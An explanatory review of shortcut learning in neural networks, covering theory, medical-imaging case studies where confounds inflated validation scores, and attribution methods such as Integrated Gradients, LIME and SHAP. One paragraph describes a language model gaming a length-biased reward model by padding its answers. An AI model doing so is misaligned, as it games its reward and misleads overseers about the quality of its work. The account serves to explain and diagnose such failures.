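A spurious feature can affect a network even if it appears in almost none of the training data. Yang and colleagues added a pattern to a few training images of one class, in two datasets of 60,000 images each and one of 50,000, and trained networks on the altered datasets. They then added the pattern to test images and calculated a spurious score, here the share of images for which the network's predicted probability of that class rose by more than 0.1.

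Yang and colleagues compared three small patterns, three patterns of random noise that covered the whole image at different strengths, and one pattern that resembled the digit one. The networks learned the strongest noise pattern most easily. Its spurious score rose significantly between zero and three marked images in all six combinations of dataset and class. The noise patterns generally scored higher than the small ones, and Yang and colleagues suggest that networks learn dispersed patterns more easily. The size of the change may matter as well as its spread, because the strongest noise pattern also changes an image a great deal, and adding it lowered accuracy even for networks that had never seen it in training.

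They also tested natural features, using photographs labelled with both the object and its setting. They removed every training image with a particular setting, such as autumn, and then put back ten that all showed the same kind of object. In five of nine trials, putting these ten back made the network mistake significantly more of the other objects in that setting for that kind.

Sagawa and colleagues' account does not obviously predict this, because relying on a mark found on three images in 60,000 spares the network from memorizing three images at most. Yang and colleagues describe the effect as partial memorization, in which the network retains only part of an image. If the network fits an unusual image partly through the mark, the mark will push other images that carry it towards the same class. No training image counts against this association, because the mark never appears with another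 label.

Although the datasets were large, the results are relevant to small ones, where many features appear only a few times. Yang and colleagues also found that networks with more parameters did not always learn the patterns more easily. This does not directly contradict the CelebA result, because they studied much rarer features and used ordinary training rather than upweighting, but it suggests that making a model smaller is not a reliable fix.

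### Features that training learns first

Another explanation is that the model learns the spurious feature first. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) analyses this using the neural tangent kernel (NTK). For any two inputs, the kernel measures how much a small training step on one changes the model's output on the other. In a very wide network, the kernel stays nearly constant during training, so researchers can calculate the course of training.

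The kernel can be broken down into independent patterns of output, its eigenfunctions, each with a number called an eigenvalue. With a squared-error loss, the part of the error that lies along a given eigenfunction shrinks over time t in proportion to

e^(−ηλt)

where η is the size of the training steps and λ is the eigenvalue. If one eigenvalue is ten times another, the larger one's error will have fallen to 1% of its starting value when the smaller one's is still at 63%.

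Lim and colleagues model the data as clusters, such as waterbirds on water or landbirds on water. They prove that directions pointing towards larger clusters have larger eigenvalues when the network is linear and the cluster centres are at similar distances from the origin. Because the majority groups are the larger clusters, the network first learns the features associated with them.

The head start would not matter much if the core feature eventually caught up. When the cluster centres are at right angles to each other, the final weight on a cluster's direction is, apart from its sign,

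w = π‖μ‖ / (σ² + π‖μ‖²)

where π is the cluster's share of the data, ‖μ‖ is the distance of its centre from the origin, and σ² is the average variance within clusters. With ‖μ‖ = 1 and σ² = 1, a cluster with 47.5% of the data gets a weight of 0.32 and one with 2.5% gets 0.024, about a thirteenth as much. If σ² is only 0.001, the weights are 0.998 and 0.96. The imbalance therefore persists after training only if examples vary substantially within each group, as real photographs do.

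The proofs assume a linear network, normally distributed clusters, and enough examples to treat the data as continuous, so they do not cover small samples. In experiments with ResNet-18 on Waterbirds and CelebA, the labels that a shortcut would give aligned more closely with the leading eigenfunctions than the true labels did. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) derives the same order of learning for a different model of the data, but only for the early stages of training.

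LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, study a nonlinear network with one hidden layer. In their data, the label depends on two inputs, each +1 or −1. It is +1 if they differ and −1 if they match, so neither input predicts the label on its own. A third input equals the label in most examples (the majority) but not in a small minority. They prove that the network learns the third input first, and exponentially fast. Once it classifies the majority confidently, the loss on those examples is low, and learning slows before the network learns the true rule. Accuracy approaches 100% on the majority and 0% on the minority, even when there are enough examples for the network to learn the true rule if the third input were absent.

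This proof does not cover small datasets either. It requires a large number of inputs and a minority share that shrinks towards zero as that number grows. Each training step also uses new examples, so the network cannot memorize a fixed set. LaBonte and Muthukumar have preliminary evidence that when the minority share stays constant, the network eventually learns the true rule but does not forget the shortcut.

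### Regularization and scarce data

Developers often discourage a model from fitting noise by adding a penalty for large weights to the loss (regularization). Ridge regularization penalizes the sum of the squared weights. If the shape and background scores always agree, a weight of 1 on shape alone has a penalty of 1, while a weight of ½ on each has a penalty of ½. The penalty therefore pushes the model to use the background, even though shape alone would give the same answers.

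In *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, Bombari and Mondelli (2025) analyse this effect when the correlation is imperfect. They measure a model's reliance on a spurious feature by replacing the core part of an input with that of another input, for example swapping a boat for a truck but keeping the blue background. If the model's output still varies with the original label, "boat", it must be using the background.

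In linear regression with many more examples than input values and no regularization, the model's reliance on the accidental feature is close to zero. Ridge regularization increases this reliance up to a point, but very strong regularization reduces it again by shrinking all of the model's outputs. When there are enough examples per input value and the core features are uncorrelated and on the same scale, the regularization strength with the lowest error on ordinary test data is one where reliance is positive and still rising. A developer who tunes regularization on such data will therefore choose a model that relies partly on the accidental feature.

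In Bombari and Mondelli's analysis, a spurious feature is simple if most of its variation lies in a few directions, as when a whole background turns from blue to grey. When they spread the background variation in photographs of boats and trucks more evenly across directions, the models relied less on the backgrounds.

Large models can behave as if they had regularization even without a penalty. For a network with fixed random weights in its first layer and many more parameters than training examples, Bombari and Mondelli prove that the output approaches that of a ridge regression with penalty strength

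2dκ / n

where 2d is the number of input values, n is the number of examples, and κ depends on how nonlinear the network is. Halving the number of examples doubles this built-in penalty, which suggests one way that scarce data could increase reliance on a confound. The number of parameters does not appear in the formula, so making an already large network larger would not strengthen the effect.

These results assume that both the number of examples and the number of input values are large, and the main formula for reliance assumes normally distributed data. The results apply when there are few examples relative to the number of input values, but not to a dataset of 20 photographs. They also describe only correlations that exist in the whole population. The measure of reliance is zero for a feature that matches the core feature only by chance in the sample, even if the model uses that feature.

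### Where the shortcut sits in a network

A deep network processes an image in a series of layers, and a shortcut could in principle come from just one of them. In *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025) tested this by training some parts of a network on data with a spurious correlation and the other parts on the same data without it. They used four types of network on Waterbirds, CelebA and CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs to which they added watermarks.

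No single part of any network accounted for the whole shortcut. Earlier layers mainly encoded the spurious feature, and later layers mainly lost the core feature. In one Waterbirds experiment, a ResNet-18 had a test error of 2.1% after training on balanced backgrounds and 18.2% after training on backgrounds that nearly always matched the bird. The error stayed at about 2% when only the final layer learned from the skewed images, and was about 7% when every layer except the last did. The final layer therefore added little error when the earlier layers had learned good features, but it added most of the error when they had encoded the background.

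The location also varied with the kind of shortcut. Networks tended to encode watermarks in earlier layers than the correlation between gender and hair colour in CelebA. These are experimental results rather than a general theory, and most come from networks already trained on a large collection of other photographs. Tsoy and Konstantinov did not vary the number of training images, so it is unknown whether a small dataset would change which layers encode the shortcut.

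## How the errors pass validation and appear in deployment

Testing a model on held-out data chosen at random from the same collection as the training data exposes most shortcuts that arise by chance, but not those that come from how the data was collected, because the held-out examples have the same confounds.

### What a random split catches

If a model relies on the bright pixel that matched 18 of 20 labels by luck, it will score only about 50% on a held-out set, and its developers will see that something is wrong.

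A very small held-out set may not reveal that a model performs no better than chance. With five photographs, a model that picks between two labels at random has a 19% chance of getting at least four right. With 200, its chance of reaching the same 80% accuracy is negligible.

Reusing the held-out set to choose between models causes a similar problem. Suppose developers train 100 models, each with a true accuracy of 50%, and keep the one that scores best on 20 held-out photographs. Each model has about a 2% chance of getting at least 15 right, so if their errors are independent, there is an 88% chance that at least one will. The winner's 75% score is a new chance correlation produced by selection, as in Freedman's paradox. With 200 held-out photographs, the best of the 100 would typically score only about 59%. Developers often keep a third set for this reason and test the chosen model on it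 once.

The split also has to keep related examples together. If one patient's X-rays are in both the training and validation sets, a model may do well by recognising the patient.

### What it misses

Suppose a validation set has 200 images and the background agrees with the label in all but four. A model that uses only the background gets 196 right, or 98%, while one that recognises birds by shape with 95% accuracy gets about 190 right. A developer who goes by validation accuracy will choose the background model.

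The four exceptions are the only evidence against the background model, which gets all of them wrong. But a model that classified half of all such exceptions correctly would also get all four wrong one time in 16. If 2% of the whole collection breaks the pattern, about one in 57 random validation sets of the same size will contain no exceptions.

Repeating the random split does not help, because every split has about the same proportion of exceptions. A larger validation set from the same source gives a more precise estimate of the same misleading 98%.

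If the background matches the label in only one in ten images in deployment, the accuracy of a model that relies only on the background falls to 10%, far below guessing. Large drops also happen in practice. In a 2026 comparison on limited data, one model scored 97.5% in validation but 51.1% on a balanced test.

Medical studies often report the area under the curve, or AUC, instead of accuracy. The AUC is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with the disease than to one without it, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

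### Pneumonia in three hospital systems

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used a large dataset from only three sources. Of its 158,323 chest X-rays, 112,120 came from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and 3,807 from a network in Indiana. They trained DenseNet-121, a standard image network, on the NIH and Mount Sinai X-rays and kept the Indiana X-rays for an external test, meaning a test on data from a source not used in training.

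A model trained to detect pneumonia in X-rays from NIH and Mount Sinai had an AUC of 0.931 on held-out X-rays from both hospitals together, and 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. The pooled AUC was suspicious even without the Indiana result, because the model's AUC was only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai X-rays alone and 0.733 on the NIH ones alone. Pooling raised the AUC because the model could also gain by telling the hospitals apart. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of X-rays had the pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% at NIH. Mount Sinai accounted for 91% of the pneumonia cases in the pooled data but only 20% of the other X-rays. Ranking every X-ray by its hospital's pneumonia rate, without looking at the image, gave an AUC of 0.861.

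A separate network correctly identified the hospital for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from NIH and Mount Sinai. One strong cue was the metal token that technicians place in the image to mark the patient's left or right side, but covering the token would not have been enough to hide the hospital. When Zech and colleagues divided 100 NIH X-rays into 49 regions each, on average about 36 of the regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

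To test whether the difference in pneumonia rates was responsible, they put together five groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. Every group had an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, but the share of cases from each hospital varied.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC on held-out data from both | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
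| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The internal score rose with the difference between the hospitals, but the gain did not carry over to Indiana. This is good evidence that the confound inflates the internal score. The evidence that it makes the model worse elsewhere is weaker, because Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases and the confidence intervals in the last column are wide. The model trained on all the pooled data did better in Indiana than models trained on NIH alone (0.725) or Mount Sinai alone (0.756), although these intervals overlap too. Pooling the hospitals may well have helped the model, even though it made the validation score misleading.

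The problem also occurs within a single hospital. At Mount Sinai, a network correctly distinguished portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department in all 6,254 test images. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%). The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the archive stored the emergency images with inverted colours. Zech and colleagues noticed this only after looking through the images by hand.

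### Hip fractures at one hospital system

A large dataset can still contain few examples of the condition a model is meant to detect. *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (Badgeley, Zech and colleagues, 2019) uses 23,602 hip X-rays from 9,024 patients in the Mount Sinai system. Only 572 of the 17,587 training images showed a fracture. The model's AUC was 0.78 on randomly chosen test images.

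The researchers changed the mix of test images rather than testing the model at another hospital. Each new test set kept all 207 test images with fractures and included a similar number without. From one set to the next, the patients without fractures resembled the fracture patients in more ways.

| How the fracture-free images were chosen | AUC |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.77 |
| Matched on age and sex | 0.76 |
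| Matched on all patient variables, including pain and a recent fall | 0.67 |
| Matched on patient variables and hospital variables, such as scanner and department | 0.52 |

The 95% confidence interval for the last figure runs from 0.46 to 0.58, so the model may have done no better than chance. Its earlier success had come from traces of patient characteristics and of how the hospital had handled the case. The same image features identified the scanner model with an AUC of 1.00 and predicted whether a doctor had ordered the scan as a priority with an AUC of 0.79. Hospital variables alone predicted fracture with an AUC of 0.89. Matching patients only on age and sex, as some earlier studies had done, would have hidden the problem.

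This model, however, had little chance of learning what a fracture looks like. Badgeley and colleagues shrank each X-ray to 299 by 299 pixels, passed it through a network trained on everyday photographs, and compressed the output to ten numbers before fitting a simple classifier. A thin crack might be lost in that compression. The scanner model was the best predictor of eight of the ten main directions of variation among the images. The result therefore shows that a fracture detector can score 0.78 without detecting fractures, but it doesn't show that a network able to detect them would fail to use them.

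They applied the same kind of test to an earlier model by Gale and colleagues, and its AUC stayed at 0.99 even with full matching. That model had about twice as many training images, 12% of them with fractures, and it first cropped each image to the hip joint and kept it at high resolution. The test was less strict, though, because fewer recorded variables were available to match on. Comparing only two models also can't show which of the differences mattered.

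### COVID-19 X-rays from separate sources

Early in the pandemic, X-rays of COVID-19 patients were scarce, and several groups combined the few they could find with older X-rays of other patients. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt such a dataset for *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. The positive images came from an online repository of 408 X-rays from 262 patients, many of them cropped from figures in scientific papers. The negative images came from the 112,120 NIH X-rays. Almost any consistent difference between the two sources therefore predicted the disease nearly perfectly.

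They also built a second dataset that seemed safer because its positive and negative images all came from the region of Valencia in Spain. The 1,596 positive images came from several hospitals, while the 96,270 negative ones came from a single hospital and were taken in an earlier period. They trained networks on each dataset and tested them on both.

Both models had an AUC above 0.99 on held-out images from the same dataset. On the other dataset, their AUCs fell to 0.76 and 0.70. They lost roughly half of their advantage over guessing, so collecting images from one region had not removed the confound.

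DeGrave and colleagues considered other explanations for the drop. The performance of simpler models fell as much as that of the large network. Some Spanish patients had tested positive without visible signs in the lungs, which would have made the external test unfairly hard. But the drop remained when the researchers counted X-rays as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs in them.

The researchers looked for cues the model might be using, with heat maps and a network that redrew negative X-rays to look positive, and then tested those cues by editing images. They swapped the markers showing the patient's left or right side between one negative and one positive X-ray. The predicted probability of COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to about 50% for the negative image, and fell from nearly 100% to about 99% for the positive one. Both changes were much larger than those from most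 of the 1,000 random patches of the same size that they swapped for comparison. Moving the shoulders in a negative image to the top corners, where they tended to appear in positive images, multiplied the predicted odds of COVID-19 several hundredfold, though the model still classified the image as negative.

Only a few images were edited, so the edits show that the models used the markers and shoulder position, but not how much of the total score depended on each. *The pitfalls of using open data to develop deep learning solutions* (2021) also supports the general finding. It tested three published COVID-19 models that had AUCs above 0.93 on COVIDx, a popular public dataset, and all three did far worse on outside data and on a hospital's own X-rays.

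It is unclear whether any patient was harmed. The Allen School (2021), the researchers' department at the University of Washington, reported that several hospitals had installed one such system, COVID-Net, but that nobody knew whether they used it for treatment or only for research. DeGrave thought clinical use was rare or nonexistent, because doctors usually diagnosed the disease with a laboratory test.

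### Alzheimer's disease detected from silence

The fourth dataset, the Pitt corpus, is small. It contains recordings of elderly people, some with Alzheimer's disease, describing a picture, and researchers have used it widely to train models that detect the disease from speech. In *Clever Hans Effect Found in Automatic Detection of Alzheimer's Disease through Speech*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2024) used one recording per person. In each of five rounds, they trained a speech network on 204 recordings and tested it on a different 51. Accuracy was 97.2%, compared with 78% to 81% for the same method on three other datasets.

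They then cut out all the speech and trained the network on the silences between the words, joined together. It did even better, with 98.9% accuracy. Its accuracy on silences from the other datasets was between 57% and 61%.

In another test, they trained a model on the patients' and healthy volunteers' speech and ran it on the interviewer's voice. It still identified which interviewees had Alzheimer's disease 83.1% of the time, compared with 64.1% for a Mandarin dataset. Interviewers may speak differently to people with dementia, which could explain some of this but cannot explain the result on silence. Liu and colleagues blame background noise and other recording conditions.

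Finally, they removed steady noise from the recordings, evened out the volume and trained again. Accuracy fell to 82% with speech and 63.1% with silence. Since 63% of the people whose recordings they had selected had Alzheimer's disease, a model that always gave that diagnosis would do about as well as the one trained on cleaned silence. Noise removal could also have destroyed real signs of the disease, but the same cleaning barely changed the accuracy on the Mandarin speech.

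Five rounds of testing on different people had not revealed the problem, but they did rule out coincidence. A noise that matched the diagnosis by chance in the training recordings would not have kept matching it in the test recordings.

### How the error appears in use

The most visible sign of a shortcut is a drop in performance at a new site, but this does not prove that the model uses one, because patients, equipment and labelling rules may all differ there. Performance can fall even within the same institution. *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability* (Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues, 2024) reports a COVID-19 model with an AUC of 0.76 on data from 9,860 patients. The AUC was 0.67 on a second set from the same institution, which had 5,893 patients and a collection period that ran almost a year longer.

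A shortcut can also cause errors in one group of patients at every site, including the original one. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest tube, so many X-rays of collapsed lungs show a tube. Zech and colleagues warn that a model may learn to detect the tube. It would do well at any hospital that treats the condition with chest tubes, but it could miss untreated patients in the emergency department, who most need the diagnosis. Average accuracy would hardly change if most of the test images came from treated patients.

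Models often make these errors with high confidence. In the example with 200 validation images, a model that uses only the background can learn that it predicts the label 98% of the time. The model will then assign 98% confidence to its answer on every image, including the exceptions. Its confidence looks well calibrated in validation, and a rule that refers uncertain cases to a person would not catch these errors. If the cue is absent, as when a hospital uses no side markers, the model may treat the absence as evidence for one answer.

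Even correct predictions can mislead a doctor who doesn't know what they depend on. If a fracture model already uses traces of the patient's age and recent falls, a doctor who adds those facts to the model's score counts them twice. Badgeley and colleagues simulated this by combining the image score with the patient data as if the two were independent. The AUC was 0.84, compared with 0.86 for a model trained on both together and 0.79 for the patient data alone. The double counting reduced performance only slightly in this case, and the image score still helped.

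Using a model can also break the correlation it depends on. A reward model is a network trained on people's choices between pairs of answers, and developers use its scores to train a language model. Suppose people chose the longer answer in 70% of pairs because longer answers were usually more complete. A reward model that measured only length would agree with 70% of held-out choices. A language model trained on its scores could then score well by padding its answers, and length would no longer indicate completeness. A preference for headings or bullet points could have the same effect. New pairs from the original source would not reveal the problem, because those answers come from before the padding began.

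### Tests that need no explanation method

Testing on external data is the most direct check, and several sites are better than one. It can still miss a shortcut that works everywhere, like the chest tube. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex, and whether the X-ray beam had passed from front to back or back to front, about as well at new hospitals as at the original ones. Shoulder position also differed between positive and negative images in both of their datasets. Some of the external AUC of 0.70 to 0.76 may therefore have come from shortcuts.

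Group accuracies can reveal a shortcut without data from a new site, provided that someone has recorded the suspected feature and that enough examples contradict the shortcut. If a model classifies 16 of 20 counterexamples correctly, its accuracy is 80%, with a margin of error of about 18 percentage points. Matching, as in the hip fracture study, handles many recorded variables at once but discards most of the test data. Badgeley and colleagues kept 411 of 5,970 test images.

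Content removal can reveal spurious cues without the tester having to guess them in advance. The tester deletes the part of the input that should matter, such as the speech in a recording or the lungs in an X-ray, and trains a new model on the rest. If the new model still predicts the label well, the rest contains a cue that the original model could have used, but this does not show that it did. To find out, Liu and colleagues cleaned the recordings, which reduced accuracy on full speech by 15 points. Running the original model on the altered inputs is more direct, but a low score is hard to interpret, because the model was not trained on X-rays without lungs and may fail for that reason alone.

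Someone still has to judge whether what remains is medically relevant. Parts of the body outside the lungs might show real signs of a disease, and pauses in speech might be real signs of dementia. Liu and colleagues joined the silent segments together, so the length of individual pauses could not have been an easy cue.

Deleting the lungs also cannot reveal a cue that lies inside them, such as the sharpness or contrast of the whole image. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* tests for these cues with classifiers that each respond to one property. If a classifier that responds only to sharpness can separate the positive images from the negative ones, sharpness is a potential shortcut in that dataset. The method found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx but not in three datasets compiled by medical professionals. It cannot rule out shortcuts based on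 properties for which nobody has built a classifier.

### Traces of the camera

Many developers with little data start from a vision encoder, a network somebody else has already trained on a huge collection of photographs. The encoder turns each image into a list of numbers, and a small classifier learns from those numbers. Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) found in *Invisible Shortcuts* that the numbers contain traces, generally invisible to people, of the camera and of the image processing, such as the strength of JPEG compression.

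They trace this to correlations in the encoders' own training data. For example, photographs of football tend to have longer focal lengths than photographs of plots of land. In ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, compression settings correlate slightly with what the picture shows. The correlation is weak, at 0.047 on a scale from 0 to 1 in the smaller version and 0.067 in the larger, but encoders trained on the larger version still carried stronger traces.

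The two versions differ in other ways, so Stojnić and colleagues also controlled the correlation directly. They gave each ImageNet class its own compression setting and varied the proportion of images compressed with their class's setting. As this proportion rose, the networks' features contained more information about compression, and also about resizing and camera make, which the researchers had not manipulated.

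Strong correlations between class and compression lowered accuracy on the original test photographs but raised it on test photographs with the same pairing as the training set. A developer who validated only on matching photographs would have concluded that the stronger confound made a better model.

A further experiment varied the compression of the comparison images that a simple classifier used to identify a photograph. In one case, the images of the correct class had the same compression setting as the photograph, and in the other, the images of the wrong classes did. The accuracy gap between the two cases grew with the strength of the correlation in training, so the traces in the features also affected decisions about content.

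The effect appeared even in networks trained on 6.4 million captioned photographs from the web, where a stronger correlation between topic and camera settings produced more interference. Stojnić and colleagues did not test medical images or small datasets. But if the sick and healthy patients in a small study were imaged on different scanners, an encoder that already represents such differences could make it very easy for the final classifier to use them. People looking at the images might not think to balance the data by scanner.

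## Explaining single predictions: heat maps, feature removal and counterfactuals

Methods for explaining a single prediction take one input, such as an X-ray, and a trained model's output for it. Most return an attribution, which is a set of scores for the parts of the input, and a developer then looks for high scores on parts that should not matter. The methods calculate the scores differently, and some can give those parts low scores even when the model depends almost entirely on a shortcut.

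A toy model makes the differences easier to follow. Suppose a chest X-ray has two features, each equal to 1 if it is present and 0 if it isn't. The core feature is visible disease in the lungs, and the spurious feature is a hospital's tag in the corner. The model computes

f = 0.2 × core + 3 × tag

and predicts the disease if f is above 0.5. The tag decides every case. A healthy patient with a tag scores 3 and gets the diagnosis, while a sick patient without one scores 0.2 and doesn't.

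### Input gradients

The gradient for a pixel is the rate at which the output changes when that pixel changes slightly and everything else stays the same. Standard software computes it for every pixel in one backward pass through the network, and the results form a heat map. In the toy model, the gradients are the weights, 0.2 and 3, for every X-ray, so the corner would stand out in the heat map even for an X-ray without a tag.

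Real networks are not linear, and their outputs often level off. Suppose the toy model's output is capped at 1. For a sick patient with a tag, f is 3.2, far above the cap, so a slight change to either feature does not affect the output. Both gradients are zero, even though the tag determined the prediction. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) report in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* that this problem leads gradient maps to highlight irrelevant features.

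### Integrated Gradients and the missing tag

Their own method, Integrated Gradients, avoids the flat region by starting from a baseline, a reference input x′ that stands for the absence of any content. For images, they suggest a completely black picture. The method adds up the gradients along the straight line from the baseline to the actual input x. The score of feature i is

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ] dα

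where F is the model's output and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In practice, 20 to 300 gradient calculations approximate the integral.

With the capped output and a baseline of zero for both features, f rises along the line as 3.2α and reaches the cap at α = 0.3125. The gradients are 0.2 for the disease and 3 for the tag up to that point, and zero after it, so the scores are 0.0625 and 0.9375. They add up to 1, the difference between the outputs at the input and at the baseline. Integrated Gradients scores always add up to this difference, a property called completeness.

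Without the cap, the scores for a sick patient with a tag are 0.2 for the lungs and 3 for the tag, which exposes the shortcut. For a sick patient without a tag, they are 0.2 and 0. The map then highlights only the lungs and nothing in it looks wrong, although the model missed the disease because the tag was absent. The tag scores zero because of the factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) in the formula. As *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method and Extensions* (2022) points out, any input that equals its baseline value gets a score of zero.

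A developer therefore has to look at an X-ray with the tag. If few X-rays have one, a small random selection may contain none. A method that uses a black baseline gives a black cue, such as the border left by cropping, a score of zero even when the model uses that cue.

A different baseline can reveal the absent tag. If the baseline is an X-ray with a tag, the missing tag scores −3, though a heat map that shows only positive scores would leave it out. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, show that a zero baseline can be arbitrary. In their example, a linear model uses height, weight and gender. For a particular man, gender scores 0 if the data record men as 0 but −10 if they record men as 1, although the model's predictions are the same.

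Other methods depend on similar choices. Sarpong and Commey (2026) conclude in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that every attribution method makes assumptions, and they ask researchers to report those assumptions along with the heat map.

### LIME's linear fit

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, needs only the model's outputs. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed it to approximate a complicated model near one input with a simple one. For an image, the program first divides the picture into patches of similar pixels. It then makes many copies with random patches greyed out and runs each copy through the model. Finally, it fits a linear model h that predicts the output from the list of patches that remain, by minimising

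Σ π(z) × (f(z) − h(z′))²

Here z is an altered copy, z′ marks each patch as kept (1) or removed (0), and π(z) is a weight, larger for copies closer to the original. The coefficients of h are the patches' scores. The program limits how many patches get a score so that a person can understand the result.

In the toy example, keeping or removing each of an X-ray's two features gives four possible copies, which score 3.2, 3, 0.2 and 0. A linear model with coefficients 0.2 and 3 fits these scores exactly. If the X-ray has no tag, greying out the empty corner barely changes the X-ray's score, so the corner gets an importance near zero.

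For text, LIME removes words instead of patches, so a word missing from the text can't get a score. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, call this property missingness and treat it as desirable. It makes sense when the aim is to divide credit among the parts that are present, but it hides a shortcut that depends on a word being absent.

Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME on a classifier that sorted online newsgroup messages by whether they were about Christianity or atheism. The classifier was right on 94% of held-out messages. The explanations gave high scores to words such as "Posting", which comes from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism. The classifier was right on only 57.3% of a new collection of web pages about the two subjects.

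Another classifier, trained after many such words were removed, was less accurate on the original test messages (88.6%) but more accurate on the web pages (69.0%). When crowdworkers with no expertise in machine learning saw explanations of both classifiers' predictions, they were good at choosing the one that worked better on the web pages.

### Wolves, huskies and snow

In the best-known test of LIME, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to find out whether people would notice. They chose only 20 photographs of wolves and huskies, by hand, so that every wolf was on snow and no husky was. They then trained a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, on features from an early layer of Inception, an existing image network. On 60 other photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" if there was snow, or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise.

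The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They first saw ten photographs with the classifier's predictions, eight of which were correct. The two errors were a wolf without snow, which the classifier labeled a husky, and a husky on snow, which it labeled a wolf. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it worked. They then saw the same photographs with LIME explanations and answered the same questions.

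| | Before the explanations | After the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or background as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The change is large, but no comparison group looked at the photographs twice without explanations, so some of it may have come from having more time or being asked again. The task was also fairly easy. Both errors pointed to the snow, and nearly half of the students had already thought of it. Other user studies have tried a harder test, using shortcuts that nobody suspects.

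The study's classifier was a logistic regression, and its training photographs had been chosen to make it tell wolves from huskies by snow. Later accounts sometimes make the study sound like a discovery about ordinary networks. For example, Samek and Müller (2019), in *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, cite it as showing that "current deep neural networks" distinguish the two animals mainly by snow.

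*LIMEtree* (2020) questions LIME's explanation. If the program replaces a patch of snow with its average colour, the off-white patch still looks like snow, so the model's output may barely change. Explanations of the husky photograph varied with the colour used to cover the patches. This is a weakness of LIME, but the *LIMEtree* test used a different model from the wolf and husky classifier, one whose labels also included "chihuahua" and "Eskimo dog". The 60 extra photographs are separate evidence that the 2016 classifier did use snow or something that looked like it.

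### Shapley values and shared credit

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. In an attribution, the features are the players and the model's output is the payoff. If v(S) is the output when only the features in the set S are present, the score of feature i among d features is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over every set S that does not contain i. This is the average change in the output when feature i joins the others, over all the orders in which the features could join.

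In the toy model with its output capped at 1, the disease and the tag can be introduced in two orders. If the disease comes first, it adds 0.2 and the tag adds 0.8. If the tag comes first, it adds 1 and the disease adds nothing. Averaging over the two orders gives Shapley values of 0.1 for the disease and 0.9 for the tag, close to the 0.0625 and 0.9375 from Integrated Gradients.

The two methods can disagree much more than this. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a model that outputs the smaller of two inputs. With inputs of 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients assigns all the credit to the input of 1, while Shapley values split it equally. The researchers admit that preferring one method to the other is somewhat subjective. But if the input of 3 were a bright tag, Integrated Gradients would score the tag zero, even though removing it would reduce the output to zero.

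Calculating Shapley values exactly requires the model's output for every set of features. With 196 image patches, that is about 10⁵⁹ sets, so programs estimate the values from samples. Lundberg and Lee's version, SHAP, can do this with a linear fit like LIME's. They proved that, with a particular weighting of the copies, the fit gives the Shapley values.

Most models can't run with a feature missing, so the program must fill in a value. The marginal version draws missing values at random from the data, ignoring the features that are present. The conditional version draws values that typically occur with those features. The table compares the results for a sick patient whose X-ray has a tag, assuming half of all patients have the disease, half of all X-rays have a tag, and the disease and tag are both present or both absent in 95% of cases.

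| Filling in missing features | Score for disease | Score for tag |
|---|---|---|
| Zero baseline | 0.2 | 3 |
| Marginal | 0.1 | 1.5 |
| Conditional | 0.73 | 0.87 |

The conditional scores are nearly equal because a patient with the disease probably has a tag too, so knowing about the disease raises the expected output almost as much as knowing about the tag. If the model ignored the disease and computed 3 × tag, the disease would still score about 0.68. Chen and colleagues warn that conditional values spread credit among correlated features even if the model does not use them all. This hides a shortcut most when the dataset has a strong confound.

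The marginal version has a different weakness. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) shows that it can evaluate a model far outside the training data, on combinations of feature values that may be physically impossible. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) treats the two versions as answers to different questions, one about the model and the other about relationships in the data. A developer checking for a shortcut wants to know about the model, so the marginal version is the better choice. The developer needs to test the model on cases such as an X-ray with a tag and healthy lungs, even though they may be rare in the training data.

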